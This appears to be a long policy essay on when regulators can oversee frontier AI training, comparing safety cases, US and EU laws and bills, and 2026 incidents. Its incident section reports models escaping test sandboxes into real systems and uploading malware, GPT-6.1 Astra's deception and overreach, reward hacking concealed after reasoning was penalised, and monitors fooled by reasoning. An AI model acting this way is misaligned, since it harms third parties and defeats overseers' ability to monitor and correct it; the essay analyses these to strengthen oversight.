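Under a later US procedure, the licence lists the final tests. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *10 CFR 52.103(g) Basis Document*, the licence for Unit 3 of the Vogtle plant in Georgia originally contained 875 entries, each specifying inspections, tests or analyses and the results required. NRC staff reviewed every notice that the company had completed an entry, and independently inspected a sample. By July 2022, amendments approved by the NRC had reduced the number of entries to 398, partly by merging some and removing duplicates. The company could therefore change the plan, but only with the NRC's approval and on the record.

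A reactor without fuel cannot melt down, so the regulator can leave many questions open during construction, but a partly trained AI model can already run, and someone can steal it. Raising a reactor's power in steps is probably a better analogy for a training run than the construction permit, because each step gives the regulator evidence from a working system.

### How a safety case became paperwork

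In September 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel met a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case, which had taken nearly four years and more than £400,000 to produce. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" (quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*). The people involved widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years.

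Haddon-Cave (2017), who wrote the inquiry's report, described the failure to nuclear engineers eight years later in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. He explained that the original manufacturers wrote the case without involving the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation although 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, were still open or poorly controlled. Haddon-Cave called the result "paper safety". The Review nevertheless recommended keeping safety cases, provided they became shorter and the regulator or the armed services wrote them with help from operators. It also proposed renaming them "Risk Cases", since their purpose is to manage risks rather than assume safety.

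A safety case written before training will always contain open questions, because the model doesn't exist yet. It can still constrain a project if unanswered questions can stop the work. Officials called the Nimrod safety case complete while questions were still open, and the aircraft kept flying. Under US nuclear rules, by contrast, an unresolved safety question can keep a finished plant from operating. An AI developer could similarly set a deadline for each open question, such as a date or an amount of training computation, and stop training if it has no answer by then.

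### Safety cases for AI so far

Published research offers little sign that developers have written safety cases before training. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, reviewed the literature on AI safety cases and found that it mostly concerns whether to release a model that already exists. They did not examine companies' internal files, which may contain earlier cases. They contrast this focus with aviation, where an aircraft's safety rests on engineering decisions throughout its development as well as on test results. They also object to a separate "pretraining safety case", proposed by other researchers, because decisions at one stage affect the others. They favour a single case that begins with the design and continues until the system is retired.

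Company commitments have been weak as well. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) proposed that developers promise not to scale up further until a safety case shows that the system is safe. But the essay *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* found that no company's safety framework came close to clearly promising rigorous safety cases, let alone provided a way to enforce that promise.

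One of the most explicit published safety cases is Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model that already existed. It argues that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend). *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) could not establish whether the case played any part in the decision to release the model. The reviewers also challenged the premise that people under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million without anyone needing to hide anything.

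The reviewers wanted the case to state how long it would stay valid and what behaviour would invalidate it. They were particularly concerned because the model's safety depends on its lacking certain abilities, and developers deliberately improve some of these. For example, an assistant that understands its own situation is more useful but may also be better at scheming.

Buhl and colleagues' sketch allows for a year of expected gains from better tools and prompts, and for additional training of up to 10% of the pretraining computation, after which the case expires and the developer must write a new one. That might suit a released model, but a case written at the end of pretraining could expire before post-training was over, since post-training can exceed the 10% limit.

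Some researchers therefore propose "dynamic" safety cases, which developers update as evidence arrives. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists several obstacles: the volume of incoming data, the difficulty of revising an argument automatically when a model's behaviour changes, and the lack of common standards. Human review is also slow. Six people spent about a day a week for three months on the DeepMind case. At that pace, reviewers who started on the first day of the hypothetical run would finish shortly before pretraining ended.

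A more basic problem is that no one yet knows how to write a robust argument that a frontier model is safe. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues accept that this applies to their own work at the UK AI Security Institute, and conclude that full and correct safety cases are not yet possible.

### Is it only a promise?

In a safety case written before training, claims about the model's abilities are largely promises, since the developer has no model to show. A stopping condition is also a promise, but a regulator can enforce it if the test is precise and someone other than the developer can stop the run.

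The developer also must not be able to avoid the test. METR's template requires new tests at least every six months, and whenever a model uses at least four times as much effective compute (a measure that also counts gains from better algorithms) as the last one tested. Suppose the invented developer tested a model trained with 10²⁶ operations just before starting the new run, and its algorithms have not improved since. The new model uses three times as much computation and takes 156 days to train, so the developer could finish without reaching either trigger. METR describes many of the template's details as illustrative, and a regulator could instead require tests at fixed points within the run.

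If training continues until a regulator orders a halt, delays in testing or review favour the developer. The regulator could instead approve training only up to the next test, as with the reactor's power steps, and require an acceptable result before training continues. At the invented filing's price of $4.8 million a day for a hundred thousand chips, a two-week review could then cost the developer about $67 million unless it had other work for the chips. Developers would press for quick decisions, and a regulator without enough skilled staff might give in.

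The regulator can enforce only the condition in the filing, so even with perfect enforcement, a developer could comply and still train a dangerous model. In the example, the 70% limit comes from a pattern in earlier models, and the new model may not follow that pattern. It might be able to break into networks while solving only 60% of the software tasks.

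## What laws and bills have required, and when

No law in the United States or the European Union has yet required a developer to predict a model's abilities before training it and then held the developer responsible for the prediction. The first draft of a California bill came closest, in February 2024. A US executive order and the EU's AI Act required developers to report some training runs in advance, but later American laws and bills mostly impose duties at or near a model's release. Nearly all the American texts use the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but they differ in when their duties apply, often because of a short phrase such as "before initiating training" or "before deploying".

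### Six months' notice, for a while

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, large general-purpose models that could endanger national security or public health. Companies had to report their ongoing and planned training, how they protected it, who held the resulting weights, and the results of adversarial tests on the finished model. Because the order covered planned training, the reporting duty could apply before a training run began.

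The department sent companies a compulsory survey in January 2024. In September it proposed a permanent system (Federal Register, 2024). Every quarter, a company would email the department if it was conducting a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations or planned to start one within six months. A notice due on 15 April, for example, would cover plans up to 15 October. The company would then have 30 days to answer the department's questions, and less time to provide corrections and clarifications.

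Suppose the developer in the invented filing starts its run on 1 May. If it settled its plans by mid-January, it would have reported them in the January notice and answered the questions by about the end of February. If it decided in early April, it would give notice two weeks before the run began, but its answers might arrive two weeks after. If it decided on 20 April, its first notice would be due on day 75 of the run, and its answers would be due after pretraining had ended. The first case is probably the usual one because frontier runs take a long time to plan, but a quarterly timetable leaves room for a company to decide late.

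Anyone acquiring a very large computing cluster would also have had to report it. The proposed reporting threshold was 10²⁰ operations per second, enough to reach 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days at full speed. These reports would have shown officials who could carry out a large training run, giving them a partial check on whether developers' notices were complete.

The proposal gave the department no power to delay a run. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a law meant to ensure that American industry can supply the armed forces, so its stated purpose was to learn which models the defence industry could use and how reliable they were. Under that Act, someone who wilfully refuses to answer faces a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The questions did not have to cover expected capability, although officials could have asked about it under a general heading for "other information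 pertaining to the safety and reliability" of models.

Officials estimated that at most 15 companies were above the thresholds and that the paperwork would take 5,000 hours a year in total. Split among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of one person's work. This supports Belfield's reply to the objection about burden, at least for a filing without a capability forecast.

President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce had not finalised its proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), and the quarterly notices never began. Researchers therefore have no series of American filings to compare with the models that followed.

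### California's rule for honest mistakes

Senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024. The first draft based a developer's obligations on a forecast. Before starting to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, or one of comparable strength, the developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, it had to reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one, with a margin for safety and for later modifications. Hazardous capabilities included making it much easier to cause mass casualties with a biological weapon, or to cause $500 million of damage through a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

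A developer could make the determination if the new model would score below an existing safe model on the relevant tests and would have no greater general capability. It then had to certify its reasons to a new state office under penalty of perjury, and was exempt from most of the bill's other duties. Before training, a developer that could not make the determination had to secure the model, build in a way to shut it down completely and write a safety protocol. It could not train the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

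The draft also covered forecasts that turned out to be wrong. A developer that made a good-faith error still complied with the law if it did two things:

1. It reported the error to the state within 30 days of finishing training.
2. It stopped operating the model until it had put in place the precautions that it had skipped.

Later drafts renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" but kept this arrangement for some months.

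This draft came closer than any other bill to a rule on forecast error, and its basic idea seems sound. A developer surprised by its model would have had to leave that expensive model idle, though it would not have been fined, so it had a reason to forecast carefully. For other violations, the draft allowed fines of up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, and up to 30% for repeat offences. For the invented run, with its $480 million computing cost, 10% comes to $48 million.

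However, the remedy came too late to protect the model during training, which was part of the precautions' purpose. A developer that wrongly forecast a harmless model would have trained a dangerous one without them, and switching off the original later would not bring back a stolen copy. The draft also required capability tests after training only for models without a determination. A developer that had certified its model as harmless therefore had less duty to check for a mistake, and the 30-day deadline would have had little effect if the developer didn't check.

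The hypothetical developer probably could not have used the exemption. Its forecast of 45 to 65% leaves a one-in-five chance of a result outside that range, so the forecast hardly excludes anything. A company building the strongest model yet also cannot show that the model will be weaker than an existing safe one. The clause on errors would have mattered mainly to companies that were training large models but were some way behind the leaders.

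By the time the legislature passed the bill in August 2024, it had removed the determination, the clause on errors and the new state office. The final version applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Developers still needed security, a shutdown capability and a written protocol before training began, but they no longer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm until before its use or release.

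Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting mainly to its coverage. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

### State laws after the veto

Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, exactly a year later. It covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those the company intends to use. The definition therefore includes planned computation, but the duties do not attach to particular training runs. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, and review it every year. It must also publish a report on each new model before or at release, and send the state a summary of the risks from its internal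 use of models, normally every three months. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

The framework will usually exist before a run begins, and it may describe what the company does at each stage of training. But an official who read it the day before the invented run would learn only the company's general procedures. The law would not require the company to tell the official that a run was about to start, how large it would be or what the company expected from it.

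SB 53 also treats honest mistakes differently from the 2024 draft. It forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but excuses those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. To be excused, the developer does not have to report the error within a fixed time or stop using the model. The exception is a sensible defence against an accusation of lying, but it gives the state no way to learn from a failed forecast.

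New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change. An earlier version would have required a company to write and publish a safety protocol before training its first model of this size. Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The amended act takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

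Illinois followed with SB 315, which the *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) groups with the other two as "closely related State frontier-safety statutes". In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the think tank CSIS describes an emerging consensus among legislators on a duty to publish safety frameworks and follow them. That is a change from 2023, when OpenAI openly supported licences for powerful models.

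Congress may override these state laws. A June 2026 federal draft called the Great American AI Act included a three-year bar on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. DLA Piper warned in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the bar could displace all three.

### Two weeks' notice in the European Union

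The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the earliest notice of any measure described here that is now in force. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition "or it becomes known that it will be met".

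The second phrase can move the deadline to before the run. At the invented developer's rate of 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, training passes 10²⁵ operations after about 80 hours. If the two weeks began only then, the notice would be due around day 18. But the developer has planned a run thirty times the threshold, so it knows in advance that the run will cross it. If it settled the plan a month before the run, it would have to notify the Commission about two weeks before training began.

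This reading follows a recital in the Act, one of the paragraphs that set out the reasons for an EU law. The recital states that developers allocate computing long in advance, so they can know before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission therefore expects providers to estimate the total computing before a large pretraining run begins. If a run starts small and grows, the company might not know this until training is well under way, and notifying during training is then not a breach.

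The notice contains much less than a declared plan. The provider has to show that the model meets the condition for systemic risk, which it can do with a count of operations. It forecasts capabilities only if it wants an exception. It may then argue, along with its notice, that the model does not pose systemic risk despite its size, and the guidelines let it cite expected test results as well as actual ones. The Commission can reject the argument. This somewhat resembles the first draft of SB 1047, under which a company could also escape further duties by forecasting limited abilities, but in Europe a regulator reviews the forecast before it has any effect.

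Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The main amendment so far, the Digital Omnibus of July 2026, dealt mostly with other parts of the Act. It postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

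The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out more detailed expectations. Companies sign it voluntarily and can use it to show that they comply with the Act. A signatory must write a safety framework and confirm it within four weeks of notifying the Commission. The framework divides each systemic risk into tiers, and the company must estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier that any of its models has reached. It may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, with its assumptions and uncertainties.

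This provision is closer to a required capability forecast than any other now in effect. Suppose a company states in January that it sees a 20% chance of reaching its next tier for cyberattacks within a year, and reaches it in April. The Commission can compare the written estimate with what happened. But the company defines the tiers itself, and the estimate covers its whole programme, so it may not reveal which training run the company expects to reach that tier. The Code also sets no penalty for an estimate that proves wrong. Signatories must run lighter tests at chosen points during development, which may show that an estimate is wrong before the model is finished. The full report on a model is normally due by the time the model enters the EU market.

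### Washington's orders and agreements in 2026

The Trump administration returned to oversight of individual models in June 2026, this time before release. An executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days in advance. The order expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement.

On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. In the voluntary process, officials see the model in its last weeks before release, while the export controls applied to models that were already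 available. Neither let officials see a training run before it started.

On 29 September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. (The administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general.) According to Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. These deadlines apply to a company whatever it is training. They do not require it to file a plan for a training run, though an auditor might still see one.

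### The bills before Congress

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed compulsory testing in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025. Developers would have to submit models to the Department of Energy before marketing them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The threshold is again 10²⁶ operations, and Legisletter's *S. 2938* gives the fine for non-compliance as at least $1 million a day.

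As of December 2026, three newer bills dominate the debate. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet* and find that each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, a system of evaluations, and a power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July with the Democrat Lori Trahan among its sponsors. Trahan has since produced a revised version. The July text, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has one requirement that can apply before any training starts. A large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without a current disclosure statement on file. A developer counts as large if it has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years.

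The statement would contain only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. Although the requirement resembles a licence to train, the regulator would learn who was training models but nothing about the models. The fine for going without a statement would be $10,000 a day, or $1 million over the invented run's entire pretraining, a tiny fraction of what the run costs.

Most of the July text's other duties come later or follow a set schedule. A developer would publish a report on each model by its release and send summaries of the risks from internal use about every three months. The largest companies would also hire a licensed private assessor to report at least twice a year. A company would have 90 days after first qualifying as a large developer to publish its safety framework. If it qualified on the first day of a training run like the invented one, the framework would be due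 ten days before pretraining ended.

The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders suspending a model's development, including training, after finding a present or impending risk of a catastrophe, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90. A company that defied an order could pay $10 million a day in penalties.

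Such an order probably could not prevent a run from starting. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order there, and before training the only evidence would be a forecast. The bill also defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations. On a literal reading, the invented model would not qualify until day 34, although the bill would cover its developer as soon as training began.

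Like California's law, the July text excuses inaccurate statements in a model report if they were reasonable and made in good faith. It would also have barred states from adding their own duties on catastrophic risk, but the revised version no longer applies that bar to stronger state laws. According to Hashim and colleagues, the revised bill is the least prescriptive of the three and has no binding federal safety standards.

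Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. In his announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, he promised guardrails on "frontier development", but the bill's central requirement is approval before release. Private verification organisations would assess each model. Approval at that stage depends on how quickly someone can test the models. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made this point about another proposal, warning that a federal gate "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity", referring to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre.

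The SAFE AI Act would require earlier testing. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November, followed by a discussion draft. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use as well as before release. The Secretary could block a model's release, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

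CAISI could also require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs to development. If the limit were on computing, a company would have to check its plan against the limit before starting a run. Officials could check a limit on capabilities only by testing the model, so a company would need a forecast to stay within it. The draft could therefore lead to something like a declared plan, but only if CAISI used the power that way.

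Even the bill's sponsors mostly describe it in terms of finished systems. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), an announcement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, Maloy wants companies to show they have "done their homework before those systems go into wide use". Most of the measures would take 18 months to start, though the Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt dangerous models.

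Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. The bill would let the government block the launch of a model that risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026). *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. The blocking power again applies at launch, whereas Amodei's outline for legislation would have companies assess risks when training begins.

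### The measures by starting point

| Measure and status in December 2026 | Trigger | When the main duties start | Does it reach a run before it starts? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 and proposed Commerce rule (order revoked, rule never finalised) | 10²⁶ operations | Quarterly, covering the next six months | Yes, through notice | Up to $10,000 or a year in prison for wilful refusal |
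| SB 1047, first draft (replaced) | 10²⁶ operations or comparable strength | Before training | Yes, through a forecast or precautions | Up to 10% of development cost, then 30% |
| SB 1047, final version (vetoed) | 10²⁶ operations costing over $100 million | Precautions before training, risk assessment before use | Yes, through precautions | Up to 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% |
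| California SB 53 (in force) | 10²⁶ operations; most duties also need $500 million revenue | Standing framework, model report by release | Only through general procedures | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (effective January 2027) | Similar to SB 53 | Similar to SB 53 | Only through general procedures | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act (in force) | 10²⁵ operations | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold or knowing that the model will | Often, through notice of size | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
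| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Signatories' models with systemic risk | Framework within four weeks of notice, model report normally by market entry | Partly, through estimated dates for riskier models | None of its own |
| June 2026 executive order (voluntary) | Most advanced models | Up to 30 days before release | No | None |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Participating companies | Auditors hired by 31 December 2026 | No duty tied to a run | None |
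| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (proposed) | 10²⁶ operations | Before marketing | No | At least $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act, July text (since revised) | 10²⁶ operations, with higher tiers by revenue and spending | Company registration, then a model report by release | Only through registration of the company | Up to $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order |
| MONITOR Act (proposed) | Advanced models | Approval before release | Not through its approval step | Refusal blocks release |
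| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Frontier models | Tests before internal use or release | Possibly, through limits on inputs | Civil penalties; the government may block release |

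## Incidents and decisions that test the timing of oversight

There are no American filings to study, but several events of 2026 allow a rougher test. For each, one can ask what an official would have learned from a declared plan, a check during development, and a test of the finished model.

### Safety tests that reached real companies

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in which a Claude model had entered a real organisation's systems. The company later found a fourth, from January.

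All four happened in exercises built by the same outside firm. Each model was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and neither company knew. One model got into a database holding several hundred rows of a company's live data. Another uploaded malicious software to a public library, and 15 real systems ran it. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed nothing.

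A rule that applies at release cannot cover an unreleased model, so it matters which of these models were unreleased. One was an internal research model, and the January incident involved an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6. The other two, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5, became products. But Anthropic says all four incidents occurred during tests that it regularly runs before release, which suggests that customers did not yet have either model. Anthropic's July post summarises the OpenAI case without naming the models or stating whether they were on sale.

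If Anthropic had filed a declared plan for its tests, the plan would probably have repeated everyone's mistaken belief that the exercises had no internet access, and an official who only read the document would have had no reason to doubt it. The filing would have helped if Anthropic had been required to include evidence, such as the result of trying to reach the internet from inside the exercise. Anthropic lists careful validation of every internet path among the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

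A capability forecast would have been even less useful, because a forecast of test scores would not have covered how the models behaved. The Claude models got in with basic techniques, so their skill was hardly surprising. In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. By September it had rerun parts of the tests with altered evidence, and it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. Mythos 5 kept attacking when researchers made it clearer that the setting was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

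Checks during development look better. If someone had read the records of the January tests at the time, Anthropic could probably have closed the connection before the runs with Opus 4.7, which began in April. Its staff found the fault on 23 July and stopped all cybersecurity tests the same day.

Some kinds of automatic monitoring would also have helped. When Anthropic tried its newer monitors on the incidents, those that can block a model's actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. Others, which read the model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning described the setting as simulated and the monitors treated that description as true.

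As for the finished model, the tests themselves caused the harm. They also gave no warning of it: Anthropic writes that its auditing before release "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe. It had never run a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real and had no permitted solution. Once it built one, the behaviour was easy to find. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved this way roughly 30% of the time. Testers could therefore have found the problem in the finished model, but only if they had known what to look for. (The newer models' figures are hard to interpret. They acted only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, and in this exercise they were right.)

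Closing the connection would not have prevented every incident. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own test. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given it internet access. These incidents directly support METR's earlier warning against treating a model as completely safe until its release.

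### The model that OpenAI did not release

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). It would also go beyond its instructions without checking back.

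Here, testing the model before release worked. OpenAI found the problem while it could still act, and no customer had to discover it first.

*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) describes expectations of a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially in handling tasks without human help. A filing made before training might have forecast that improvement accurately and raised no alarm. But a model that works alone for longer also has more chances to exceed its instructions, so a regulator could have asked how OpenAI would tell useful independence from overreach. The company could have designed a test for this before it had data from the new model or a product to defend.

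The plan could also have set the standard in advance. OpenAI chose the standard and decided that the model had missed it. A company that keeps its standard private can lower it without outsiders noticing. If OpenAI had filed the measure and the pass mark before training, an outsider could have checked how far the model fell short and whether OpenAI held later models to the same mark.

Tests at checkpoints might have revealed the deception while OpenAI could still easily change the post-training. How much this would have helped depends on when the behaviour first appeared. Earlier tests would also have mattered for staff, because employees might still be allowed to use a model that the company decides not to sell. Jain said that OpenAI wants development to be safe inside the company as well as for users.

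This case does not show that tests before release are enough. OpenAI's tests caught a worrying tendency and Anthropic's missed one, though both companies had every opportunity to examine their own models. Deception is also hard to test for, because a model that deceived more skilfully might have passed. Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, describes GPT-6 Astra, the model that OpenAI did release in September, as harder to monitor than its predecessors.

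### A penalty in the wrong place

Some training errors make a finished model look better than it is. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means scoring well without doing the task properly. A model penalised this way may learn to stop writing about reward hacking while continuing to do it.

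This seems to have happened in a small training run that was not part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts grew in line with those signs, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1). In a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the grading, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline in mentions.

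A tester who read only the finished model's reasoning would have seen much less talk of shortcuts and might have called it progress. Comparing the reasoning with the solutions would reveal the mismatch, as Google's analysis did, but not its cause. Testers are also limited to the tests that exist at the time. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this at its release because the relevant benchmark did not exist yet.

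A declared plan would have been more useful here than in either of the other cases. The sentence "no reward or penalty will depend on the written reasoning" describes a procedure rather than a forecast, so anyone with the training records can check it. The sentence alone would not have stopped the accident, though, because someone would still have had to check the records during the run.

Similar errors at Anthropic suggest how much checking is needed to catch them. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that the company exposed the model's chain of thought (CoT), its written reasoning, to the reward in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. Unlike Google's small run, these runs produced models that the company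 went on to use or sell.

Redwood, an AI safety research group, thinks reading 100 random examples of what the grader received would probably have caught the fault, provided the reader knew what to look for. If 8% of episodes contain an error, the chance that 100 random episodes contain none is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,200.

Rare errors are much harder to find this way. A separate fault in Opus 4.6 affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, so 100 examples would have had at most about a 1% chance of including one. An inspector would need to read at least 30,000 for a 95% chance. The faulty samples came near the end of training, where Redwood thinks even a few could plausibly affect behaviour, and it suggests concentrating some of the inspection there. Software could also inspect samples by changing only the reasoning in each one and checking whether the reward changes. Redwood guesses that one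 person could have set up a reasonably reliable process in a couple of weeks.

In an older model, Opus 4, the exposure seems to have happened because Anthropic was unclear about whether it wanted to keep the reasoning out of training at all. If so, an inspector would have found the exposure but could not have called it a departure from the plan. Having to file a rule would at least have forced the company to decide. But the rule might not have made the reasoning much more revealing, because Redwood doubts that these accidents are the main reason Claude's written reasoning reveals less than that of OpenAI's models.

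### How the cases came to light

Nobody can calculate from these cases how often each kind of check would help, because there are few of them and they became public because something went wrong and a company or newspaper revealed it. Companies don't announce runs that go to plan, so it is unclear how many uneventful filings a regulator would read for each useful one.

Even a company that wants to find its own incidents can miss some. In Anthropic's first review, an AI agent searched for relevant records and missed the set that contained the January incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. The result is somewhat reassuring, but the reviewer belonged to the same model family as the models under investigation. Anthropic has since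 agreed to an independent investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks, with access to the transcripts and to employees.

Other companies may have searched less thoroughly or kept quiet about what they found. Irwin cites a Reuters report that OpenAI agents hacked into a German website in May and used it as a message board, and that company officials had known for weeks without disclosing it. The Wall Street Journal also reported the news about GPT-6.1 Astra before OpenAI confirmed it. Google published its accident to explain why it does not penalise written reasoning, so it had a reason to choose a run that showed the harm clearly.

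Hindsight is also a problem, because once the fault is known, it is easy to name the line in a filing that would have exposed it. An official drafting a form at the start of 2026 would probably not have asked for proof that a simulated network was cut off from the real one, though any competent official would ask for it after July.

### Runs that a notice rule would have missed

Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models of 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is a serious problem for a notice rule set at that level. The hypothetical run takes 33 days and costs nearly $160 million to reach that threshold. A company could use a hundred thousand chips for a month without having to notify anyone.

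Kaplan adds that public estimates of the computation behind Claude models have typically been too high. An official who relied on them might have expected notices that Anthropic did not owe and mistaken their absence for evasion.

| Run | What is known about its size | Would a 10²⁶ rule have required notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier | Under 10²⁶ operations | No |
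| The remaining Claude models of 2026 | 10²⁶ operations or more | Yes, if above the threshold |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, from the cybersecurity incidents | Kaplan's "most" does not settle which group each belongs to | Unclear |
| Anthropic's internal research model | About as capable as Mythos 5, which does not reveal its computation | Unclear |
| Google's run with the misplaced penalty | Small, and not part of a production model | Almost certainly not |
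| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI's reported explanation concerns behaviour, not size | Unclear, and it may depend on how officials count |

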